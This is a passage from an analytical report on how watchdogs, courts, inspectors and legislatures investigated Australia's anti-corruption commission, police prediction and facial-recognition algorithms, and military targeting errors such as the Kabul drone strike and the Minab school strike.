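In July, after he had left, she discontinued her investigation of him. Begley's (2026) opinion piece *Systemic corruption at the NACC is a culture, not a legalistic nuance* contrasts this with the treatment of less powerful people. The comparison is polemical, but it points to a real gap. The public was left without a ruling, as in Sweden, where the data protection authority closed its case when the benefits agency switched off its model.

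### Who picks the next leaders

For the Commissioner and deputy roles, a panel shortlists applicants, the attorney-general picks a candidate for each position, and a joint parliamentary committee approves or rejects that candidate before the governor-general makes the appointment. Rowland (2026), in *Applications open for Commissioner and Deputy Commissioner of the National Anti-Corruption Commission*, described this process as open, competitive and merit-based.

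At a committee hearing on 26 June 2026, Sarah Chidgey, a deputy secretary of the Attorney-General's Department, said the panel would include an eminent independent person. She said naming that person would be "inappropriate and problematic" because others might try to influence them. In August the government had still not told the committee who was on the panel, according to The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank. Geoffrey Watson, a barrister who once worked for the anti-corruption commission in New South Wales, told the committee he was "absolutely shocked" and could see no reason to keep the names from members who were themselves bound to confidentiality.

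The Point's reporters also obtained documents about the first appointments. The original panel had recommended three permanent deputy commissioners, as then attorney-general Mark Dreyfus had asked. Dreyfus then appointed two permanent deputies and one acting deputy. That panel also included an eminent independent member, and David Shoebridge, a Greens senator on the committee, learned of it only three years later, from the reporters' documents.

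The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, proposed in May 2026 that an independent panel choose the heads of corruption watchdogs, audit offices and ombudsmen, using criteria written into law. In its report, quoted in InDaily's *Anti-corruption boss to face grilling after resignation* (2026), the group said this would stop ministers from running a closed process that favours "acceptable candidates". It also wanted corruption agencies' funding separated from ordinary budget decisions.

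The government kept its own process, and on 19 October 2026 it named Robert McClelland as its choice for Commissioner. It chose Christopher Savundra, a senior enforcement official at the corporate regulator, for one of the deputy posts. Their five-year terms are due to start on 11 January 2027, and Kilgour is acting as Commissioner until then. The government also disclosed the panel, whose members *FCFCOA deputy chief justice is planned national anti-corruption commissioner* (Carolino, 2026) lists as Katherine Jones, the panel's chair and head of the Attorney-General's Department; the retired judge Raymond Finkelstein; and Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the competition regulator.

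McClelland has been a judge since 2015, but he was attorney-general in a Labor government from 2007 to 2011, and a Labor attorney-general selected him. Although this does not make him partial, he will have to handle conflicts of interest carefully when the NACC receives complaints about former colleagues, something his predecessor failed to do.

The committee, whose members include critics of the process such as Shoebridge and the independent MP Helen Haines, approved both candidates unanimously. The vote is good evidence that the candidates were acceptable across parties, but weaker evidence that the selection process was sound, because the committee votes on one name for each post and does not choose from the shortlist.

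Some people think new leaders will not be enough. The same committee has been inquiring into the NACC's performance, and the economist John Quiggin sent it a submission in September 2026. In *The case for abolishing the NACC*, Quiggin (2026) argues that the agency has spent large sums and used extraordinary powers for little or no benefit, and that its reading of the law leaves it almost unable to act against politicians and senior officials. He would abolish the agency or replace all its senior managers.

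Seven reports in three years is a small number for a body with such powers. But the number of referrals is a poor measure of how much corruption the NACC missed, since the public can send it complaints that have nothing to do with corruption. Operation Myrtleford is also evidence against part of Quiggin's case, because the NACC's investigation found, under the existing law, serious corruption by two senior public servants.

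### Who checks the Inspector

The Inspector has no legal power to cancel a NACC decision, so in 2024 Furness could only recommend that someone else make the decision again. The NACC agreed under heavy public pressure, but a less cooperative Commissioner might have refused.

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on the National Anti-Corruption Commission oversees the Inspector. Its *Report on proposed recommendations for appointments to the National Anti-Corruption Commission* (2023) explains that the committee must approve or reject the minister's candidate for Inspector, as it does the candidates for Commissioner and deputy. The committee also receives information from the Inspector and questions her in public hearings. The courts can rule on whether she has acted within the law.

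The NACC's investigations in May 2026 covered current or former members of parliament and their staff, so politicians help to choose both the people who might investigate them and the person who oversees those investigators. Adding a second inspector would not solve this problem, because somebody would have to appoint that person as well. Every new layer would also add delay, and the dispute over the refusal to investigate had already taken nearly ten of the 21 months before Operation Myrtleford began.

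It makes more sense to end the chain with Furness, as long as she publishes her reasons and outsiders can see the evidence behind them. Outsiders can largely see it in the Robodebt case. The NACC released Robertson's report under freedom of information law, with names blacked out, and it reproduces the notes of the October 2023 meeting in enough detail for readers to judge whether Brereton should have attended.

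## Reviews of police algorithms, 2019–2026

Robodebt's investigators could start from the letters that Human Services sent to the people it accused. The letters named a sum and explained how to dispute it, and the disputes produced complaints, tribunal rulings and court files. Police who use an algorithm to decide whom to watch or where to patrol normally send no such letters. Someone stopped in the street cannot tell whether the officers acted on a score, a map or a hunch. That person has no decision to appeal, and a watchdog that relies on complaints will rarely hear of the system.

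The results of police algorithms are also harder to check than those of benefits systems. A benefits inspector who opens a flagged file eventually finds out whether the claim was correct. If software forecasts a car theft on a certain corner and a patrol sees nothing there, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have frightened off the thief. Police can also argue that criminals would exploit any details they published, which is more plausible for a watchlist than for a benefits form. The company or university that built the system often holds the code, the data or both.

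### Parked cars in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department used two prediction programmes. Operation LASER combined a list of people with a map of places. It started in one district in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 by 2018. PredPol, a commercial program, dealt only with places. It analysed ten years of crime records and marked boxes on a map where thieves were most likely to steal or break into cars in the next 12 hours.

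In May 2018 a campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, criticised the Los Angeles Police Department's predictive policing and asked the inspector general to review it, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. That August the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, ordered a review. The board's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) contains the results.

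LASER's list ranked people by points. Analysts originally gave a person five points each for gang membership, for being on parole or probation, for a past handgun arrest and for a violent crime on their record. They added one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. The 12 people with the most points in each district became its "chronic offenders", and officers might send them a letter, knock on their doors or check whether they were following the terms of their parole.

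The inspector general's staff asked for all documents on the programme and received two, on how to select people and follow up on them. Neither defined a "quality contact" or explained how to treat an arrest that had not led to a conviction. The staff then visited eight districts and found that two did not use the points. In the department's database, 112 of the 637 people had a score of zero. Among the 255 whose points the database broke down by category, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime.

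The database had no field for race, so the staff looked up the race of everyone it listed as active. About 53% were Hispanic or Latino and 31% were black, close to the shares among people the department had arrested for violent crime (49% and 34%). This comparison doesn't show whether the arrests themselves were fair.

The reviewers could not establish what the programmes had achieved. For about half of the stops, arrests and other entries in the database, they could not tell whether LASER had prompted the officers to act. To measure the effect on crime, they needed to know how long police had spent in the mapped areas. The department's figures for 2018 showed 138,498 hours in LASER zones, but 51% of that time came from vehicles that were not in service. Three of the zones included a police building, so the system counted cars parked there as police presence.

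PredPol's figures were also unreliable. Two systems that tracked the hours officers spent in its boxes gave very different totals. For one district, the first system showed 3,877 hours and the second showed 901. For another, the figures were 9 and 373. The inspector general gave up on a detailed comparison with crime rates. The staff found that about three-quarters of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most officers were probably driving past.

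Earlier studies, written by interested parties, had been more positive. Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that helped design LASER, credited it with a 56% fall in homicides in the pilot district, from 36 to 16 in one year. The firm received about US$413,000 of the roughly US$900,000 that the department spent on the programme. A published trial, whose authors included PredPol's founders, found that crime was almost twice as likely in the places the software chose as in those that human analysts chose. The trial did, however, compare the software with an alternative, whereas the inspector general did not test the forecasts.

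The department suspended the list of people in August 2018, as the review was beginning, and ended LASER in April 2019, a month after the report. It dropped PredPol a year later, citing the cost. The inspector general had recommended tighter rules and better records rather than closure, so public pressure and cost probably did more than the findings to end the programmes.

### Chicago's list of 400,000 people

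Chicago's police tried to predict who would shoot someone or be shot within 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the prediction model between 2012 and 2019, with help from US$3.8 million in federal grants. The police sent them records without names, the researchers returned the scores, and the police matched the scores to names.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that everyone whom police had arrested in the four years before a calculation got a score, even for a minor offence. By July 2018 this came to 399,412 people. The model was meant to find future victims, but it left out the many people who had been shot but had no arrest, because the police had no identifying number for victims.

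The inspector general's staff examined internal dashboards, arrest reports, training material, grant papers and the police superintendent's emails to the mayor's office. They also interviewed the lead researcher. They found that the police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and that some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. One district commander estimated that 95% of those with a score were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed only 16.3% as members.

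Senior police staff wrongly told the reviewers that no outside agency had access to the scores. The county sheriff's office had signed an agreement to receive them in 2015, prosecutors sometimes got them with case records, and the superintendent's emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether a victim or suspect had one. The reviewers knew this because they had read the agreement and the emails. Australia's Ombudsman also received misleading answers when it asked officials about a system in 2017, but its staff had relied on the officials to search the files.

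Access to the scores mattered because the scores could affect how prosecutors treated people. Under police rules, people who had received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again. The model also counted arrests that had ended in acquittal or without charges.

The inspector general called the scores unreliable, meaning that the police had no adequate basis for using them. The office did not check whether people with high scores were shot more often. The think tank RAND had evaluated the first version, but when its study appeared, the department answered that it was already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated the second to fifth versions. A police department that changes its model faster than researchers can publish can always say that the criticism is out of date.

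The police told the inspector general in August 2019 that they would end the programme, and they ended it on 1 November, a month after the federal grant ran out. They could not have continued it anyway, because the university had still not given them the model. The advisory followed in January 2020. Reporters had also had difficulty getting the list. According to *Predictive policing*, a project page by the programmer redshiftzero, the department released an anonymised version in 2017 only after a legal battle with the *Chicago Sun-Times*.

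### A force that had never checked

South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in 2017. Officers parked a van in a busy street, and software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who believed the cameras had scanned him twice, sued with support from the civil liberties group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

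The appeal judges found three faults. The rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no adequate basis in law. The force's assessment of the privacy risks was deficient for the same reason. The force had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, although public bodies in Britain must by law consider equality.

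The judges decided the third point on access to evidence. The manufacturer, NEC, would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The force also could not calculate error rates for different groups, because it automatically deleted the images of everyone the software had not matched. The judges did not find the software biased, but they held that the force could not rely on its supplier's secrecy because the duty to check for bias belonged to the police. The Hague court had reasoned in much the same way about SyRI six months earlier.

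The judgment did not ban the technology. The force rewrote its policies and, with London's Metropolitan Police, had the software tested in 2023. Years later, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, still cited the case in its *Options assessment* as a reason for new legislation.

### The Mounties and Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them, and sold police face searches of the collection. Canada's privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, whether it used Clearview, and the RCMP said no. It admitted in February 2020 that it did, after someone had stolen Clearview's client list.

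Therrien reported to parliament in June 2021. The RCMP had said publicly that it used Clearview mainly to find and rescue sexually exploited children, but Clearview's records showed hundreds of searches through RCMP accounts, and the force could not satisfactorily explain most of those searches. The supplier's data helped the investigator because the police had kept poor records.

The first denial may have been an honest mistake. Therrien found that the force had no proper system for approving new technology, so headquarters may not have known what individual officers had signed up for. This is still a concern, because a watchdog that questions only headquarters won't learn about tools that officers use without its knowledge.

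Therrien concluded that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, because a federal body may not collect information from a company that obtained it unlawfully. The force disagreed but accepted his recommendations. He had no power to order it to comply, and its use of Clearview had already ended when the company withdrew from Canada in July 2020.

### A test result that took 14 months to reach the regulator

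British police also search for faces after a crime. An officer uploads a picture from a security camera or phone, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs that forces share through the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025), a summary of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's government-owned measurement institute. The Home Office and police bodies commissioned the tests in the winter of 2023.

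The software, made by Cognitec, returned the right person more than 99% of the time at the setting police used, provided that person was in the database. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports how often it put forward an innocent person when the person searched for was not in the database. This happened in 5.5% of searches for black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people.

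These rates apply at a lower match threshold, as the Morning Star noted. The official summary omitted them and said that, at the threshold police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* describes significant differences by sex and age as well as by race.

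The police had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reconstructs the events from internal documents. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered forces to raise the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its order the following month.

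The forces had a real operational concern, because a higher threshold loses some correct matches as well as wrong ones. But a fall in leads is poor evidence of how many correct matches they lost, because many of the missing leads could have been false. The council could have asked the laboratory for that number before going back to the old setting. The Home Office and the council would not say which threshold the police were using in December 2025, so the public could not tell how close everyday searches came to the worst results.

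Home Office ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. They received the final report in April 2025 and published it on 4 December, with a consultation on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had learned of the problem only the week before. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police about the technology.

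The ICO was the only British regulator that could have ordered forces to stop these searches, and the people who knew about the bias did not tell the ICO for 14 months. The tests were independent, but the Home Office decided who would see the results and when.

The government argued in its defence that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and police treat a match as a lead, not as evidence. These checks reduce the danger, but the software picks out faces because they resemble the suspect's, so its mistakes are the ones a person is most likely to repeat. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a wrong match.

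Once the results were public, the police reissued their training and published new equality assessments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate, with help from the forensic science regulator, to examine the searches and find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing at suitable settings. In December 2025 it planned to try out the algorithm early in 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could start to adopt it in 2027, more than two years after police chiefs had learned of the problem.

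### The match that never took place

West Midlands Police used a very different kind of AI system, Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that was not designed to rate the danger a group of people poses. In 2025, a false statement from Copilot ended up in a police risk assessment of football supporters.

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should get no tickets for a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The police had recommended this, largely because of violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier. After a public outcry, the group's chair asked the force to set out its evidence in writing. In its report, dated 24 October, the force said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had not played each other.

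Two investigations overlapped. The Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, asked the force for its risk assessment and received an incomplete reply on 21 November. Newspapers then reported that Dutch police disputed parts of the force's account, and the committee opened a short inquiry. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had already asked the police inspectorate to look at how forces advise such groups, and she told it to deal with the Birmingham case first.

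The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the MPs that his force did not use AI. He put the invented match down to "one individual doing one Google search", according to Steerpike, a column in *The Spectator*. Guildford also told the inspectors that nobody had used AI for the report.

Inspectors under Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector, collected about 200 documents from the force, the council, national police units and the Netherlands, watched recordings of the planning meetings and held 20 interviews. One interviewee contradicted the chief constable and said the match had come from a Copilot search and was "an AI hallucination". Cooke reported this to Mahmood on 14 January in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). Guildford corrected his evidence to the MPs, saying he had honestly believed what his staff told him.

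Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and he traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. Others exaggerated what the Dutch had said. The report stated that 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors they had used 1,200. It accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river, but according to the Dutch police the person in the water was a Maccabi fan. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to give too much weight to information that fitted its expectations. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced its recommendation.

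The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) also found confirmation bias but blamed AI for more. The committee had seen evidence that some of the force's key claims about the violence in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. If so, Copilot helped create the picture of unusually dangerous fans, rather than just adding a false detail to it. The evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot check this. An officer had also destroyed the handwritten notes of the force's crucial conversation with the Dutch police, so neither investigation could establish exactly what was said.

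The invented match first appeared in the written report, eight days after the original decision, so it did not cause that decision. But the advisory group had planned to use the report to reconsider the ban from scratch, and the force had not had its own intelligence staff check everything in the report.

Some caution about the inspectorate's independence is reasonable, because Mahmood commissioned the review and the prime minister had already called the ban wrong. But Cooke rejected the most serious accusation against the force, and a committee with members from three parties reached a view of the force's evidence similar to Cooke's.

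Mahmood told parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford but, as Moore points out in *Home Secretary 'no confidence' in police chief after 'damming' report*, she did not sack him. Only the area's elected police and crime commissioner had that power. Fox, a lecturer in police studies, notes that Mahmood announced new powers for the Home Secretary in response. Guildford retired with immediate effect on 16 January, two days after Cooke's letter. The commissioner, Simon Foster, said Guildford had "acted with honour", according to Police Professional's *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*. Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings* reports that the acting chief constable suspended the use of Copilot.

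Cooke had stressed that he was inspecting the force, not judging individual officers. Individual conduct is a matter for the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which can open a case without a referral from the force. The IOPC (2026) said immediately that Guildford's retirement would not end its interest in him. The IOPC (2026) later announced that by August it had told Guildford, three officers and a member of staff that it was investigating their conduct. In England a disciplinary panel can bar a former officer from policing if it finds gross misconduct, whereas Australian agencies could not penalise officials who had left before the Robodebt findings.

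### Who could test and who could stop

| Body | Who chooses its head or members | Can it order a stop? | Did it test the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles inspector general | The civilian police commission | No, but the commission can | No, it analysed records of use |
| Chicago inspector general | The mayor, with the council's approval | No | No, a university held the model |
| Court of Appeal | The Crown, on an independent panel's advice | Yes, by ruling the use unlawful | No |
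| Canadian privacy commissioner | The cabinet, with parliament's approval | No | No, he used the supplier's records |
| ICO | The Crown, on ministers' advice | Yes | No |
| British police inspectorate | The Crown, on the Home Secretary's advice | No | No |
| Home Affairs Committee | MPs | No | No |
| National Physical Laboratory | The government owns it; the Home Office hired it | No | Yes |

Only one body measured how often a system was wrong, and it worked for the ministry that had bought the system. The bodies that could stop a system depended on others to test it and share the results. The inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago were closer to the police than a court is, which helped them obtain records but not a model that the police themselves did not have.

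The ICO has since audited how Essex Police and Leicestershire Police use facial recognition and found both good practice and areas for improvement, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Such an audit examines policies, training and records, so it might not reveal an error rate that only a laboratory can measure.

### Plans for a British regulator

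Several British bodies oversee police facial recognition, including the Information Commissioner's Office and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whom the Home Secretary appoints. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, parliament's science and technology office. The EU's AI Act restricts this use, but Britain has no statute written specifically for it.

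On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would pass a law on police use of biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out plans for a single independent body that will take over and extend the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. Under the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will need independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a statutory code of practice will bind every force. Police could use live facial recognition cameras only where they believe wanted people may be present.

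The new body would have no power to switch off a system itself, but in extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction against a force that broke the rules. Involving a judge protects the police from an overzealous regulator. It would also leave the specialist body weaker in this respect than the ICO, a general regulator that can already issue its own orders.

Liberty had supported Bridges in court. Its consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, asked for a "truly independent", transparent and properly funded body. Liberty also objected that the government had assumed from the start that police would use the technology more. Ministers have since paid for three times as many camera vans.

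William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan. But the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists missing details, including the body's budget, who will decide whether a technology works well enough, and which safeguards will be in the law itself and which only in the code. After the laboratory's results came out in December 2025, Webster also asked how regulators would hear promptly about such research. The November announcement requires tests but mentions no duty to send the results to the new body. The lack of such a duty kept the ICO uninformed.

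The government intends to create the body through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee, which had questioned Guildford, opened an inquiry into police technology. Its *New inquiry* (2026) cites concerns about bias in facial recognition and a failed attempt to modernise the Police National Database, which forces still use for face searches.

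## Military targeting and the Minab school strike, 2021–2026

When an air strike kills civilians by mistake, the armed forces that carried it out usually investigate it themselves, whereas a British police force that misuses an algorithm can face a court, a regulator or a committee of MPs. The armed forces hold the video, the messages and the target file, nearly all of it classified. Survivors often live in a country at war with the investigators' own and have no tribunal where they can dispute the military's account.

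### How a command investigates its own strike

In the United States, the commander in charge of an operation normally appoints an officer to investigate a strike that may have gone wrong. The officer should outrank the people whose decisions are in question. A written order sets the questions and the deadline. The officer collects logs and footage, takes statements from the people involved, and submits findings and recommendations, which the commander can accept, change or reject. The command or the defence secretary also decides how much to make public.

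A military officer investigating a strike has much better access than most outside reviewers. With the right clearance, the officer can open the target file and question the planners within days, while the Dutch parliamentary inquiry was still receiving documents 21 months after it first demanded them. But the officer is less independent, because the officer reports to a superior who may have approved the strike.

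### Ten deaths in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, US drone operators fired a missile at a white Toyota they had followed for about eight hours, believing the driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

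The most senior US officer, General Mark Milley, called the strike "righteous". Reporters then traced Ahmadi's day and found that the suspicious containers in his car had probably held water. On 17 September the head of US Central Command, which was responsible for operations in Afghanistan, admitted the mistake.

Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, ordered a further review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force. That post is separate from the Defense Department's inspector general, who is a civilian. Said was a serving general but had played no part in the operation. He questioned 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, and presented his conclusions to the press on 3 November, 66 days after the strike.

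Said found no violation of law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, because the team had decided early that the car was a threat and interpreted everything it did accordingly. The footage showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but he thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He recommended that future teams include someone whose job is to challenge the prevailing view. Austin decided in December that nobody would be punished.

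Said's full report stayed classified, and his mandate did not cover Central Command's early public statements. In January 2023 *The New York Times* obtained part of an earlier Central Command investigation through a lawsuit. It showed that analysts had concluded within three hours of the strike that it had killed at least three children, although the command had told the public that day that it had no indications of civilian deaths.

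The Kabul review therefore quickly established what had gone wrong and led to some reform. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help carry it out. The review did much less to establish who was responsible, and the public had to rely on a newspaper to learn how much the command had known.

### Israel's target lists

The Kabul team misread a video without using AI. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used software to choose targets in Gaza on a very large scale. Their report, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, described Lavender, which rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The two outlets had earlier described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings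 to attack.

According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample by hand and found that the software was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 of the people on it had little or no connection to any militant group.

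The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The Dutch state had made a similar claim about SyRI, and the judges in The Hague counted the state's failure to provide evidence against it. No court has done this with Lavender.

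Inside the army, a fact-finding team examines individual strikes, and the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, decides whether to open a criminal investigation. A UN commission of inquiry has examined the conduct of the war, but Israel refused to cooperate with it or let it in. Israel also disputes the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor has investigated Israeli leaders. No outside body is known to have seen the logs, the scores or the sample behind the 90% figure. The officers gave a detailed account and were in a position to know, but only people who work for the army could confirm it.

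### A school in an old database

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, identified victims by name, reconstructed their family trees and counted at least 157. Iranian officials and media had earlier given higher figures, from 168 to more than 175.

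In March, *The New York Times* reported a preliminary military finding on the cause: Central Command had used coordinates from a database of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The entry still showed the school building as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

A letter sent on 13 July by 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) summarises press reports based on information from officials. According to these reports, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Analysts looked at the site several more times without correcting the database entry. In July CNN reported that planners had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According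 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN about the bypassed warnings and said this had contributed directly to the strike.

### The report that stayed inside the Pentagon

Reuters reported on 5 March that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the strike. President Donald Trump said on 7 March that Iran had hit the school, and on 9 March that he was "willing to live with" whatever the investigation showed. Both statements appear in a letter that a group of UN human rights experts sent to Washington in July, published by the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2026). OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation had begun and would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who launched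 the missiles.

The inquiry was formally more independent than an ordinary command investigation. The Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, according to Egypt Independent, but never published the general's name. Members of Congress said the general submitted a first version in April.

| Date in 2026 | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The press reports a formal investigation |
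| April | The general submits a first version |
| 19 May | Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, says the inquiry is nearly over |
| June | Officials say the findings may be classified |
| 13 July | The 25 senators ask for the report within a week |
| 15 October | Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon will hold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November |
| 5 December | There is still no public report |

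Accounts differ on who was holding the report. Egypt Independent reported that Central Command had kept it since April, while the senators' letter said senior Pentagon leaders had it. In October advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told staff when it could be released, so by then the decision was above Cooper's level. Crust News, retelling Bloomberg's story, said the report had been almost finished for months.

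Cooper came closest to an official admission on 19 May, when he told Congress that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes a lawmaker complaining at the time about "endless stalling". In late June Trump still said he had not read the report and had seen nothing to convince him that the United States was responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He had also said that month that nobody had done it on purpose.

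There should also have been a separate intelligence review, which could have shown how the DIA's record stayed wrong for so long. An official told CNN in July that Central Command "locked down the investigation". In retelling CNN's story, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the military delayed the review, whereas Crust News says nobody ever ordered it.

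The DIA had its own reasons for caution, as its previous director, General Jeffrey Kruse, had lost his job after an agency analysis cast doubt on Trump's claims about the effect of American strikes. Analysts at the agency knew this, but it does not prove that anyone suppressed the review of Minab.

Congress had few ways to force the Pentagon to release the report. The July letter asked for a complete version for Congress, an unclassified version for the public, a briefing and a plan to prevent a repeat (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). All 25 signatories were Democrats, who were in the minority and could not issue a subpoena without Republican votes.

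The more serious threat, which had support from both parties, was in the Senate's draft defence bill in June. It would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). Congress had used the same method in a defence law of December 2025, which withheld a quarter of the travel money to obtain unedited videos of strikes on alleged drug boats. The 2026 draft also asked for the boat strike videos, which suggests that withholding travel money is a weak way to make a defence secretary release material he wants to keep secret.

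### What Maven had to do with it

Before the war, the Pentagon had adopted Palantir's Maven Smart System, which recommends targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports, citing senior officials, that commanders used it to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose weapons for them. The system worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams were working at once.

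Officials have given contradictory accounts of whether this software contributed to the mistake in Minab. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a common kind of human error rather than new technology. In September, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that staff cuts, reliance on Maven and outdated intelligence had all contributed. They described "a cascade of preventable failures", according to PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’* (2026), and said the military had known within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is Iranian state television and has a motive to repeat such claims, but Bloomberg's October story also says that the unpublished report finds an overreliance on AI.

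The later account deserves more weight because it comes from people who knew the results of the interviews, whereas the March officials spoke days after the investigation began. But "overreliance" could mean, among other things, that Maven proposed the school as a target based on the old entry, or that it only ranked and scheduled a target that people had already chosen. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school was on preselected lists of verified targets, which suggests that people had approved it before the war began.

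Even a well-designed program will treat the school as a naval building if the database it reads lists it as one and the only note to the contrary is in a separate tool. The program will also present the result in the same form as a recently checked target.

According to the senators' letter, the warnings that CNN described were in the system and told users that the intelligence was old. If so, some of the software worked as it should have, and people overrode it for what the letter calls "expediency". Planners can rely too much on a machine's list of targets and too little on its warnings, particularly when they are under pressure to strike hundreds of sites in a day.

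The logs would settle most of this, because they would show where the target came from and what the person who approved it had seen. Investigators with access to Maven can check this information, but nobody has published it. Until someone does, it is reasonable to say that AI was part of the process that failed, but too early to say that it caused the failure.

### The people who might have checked

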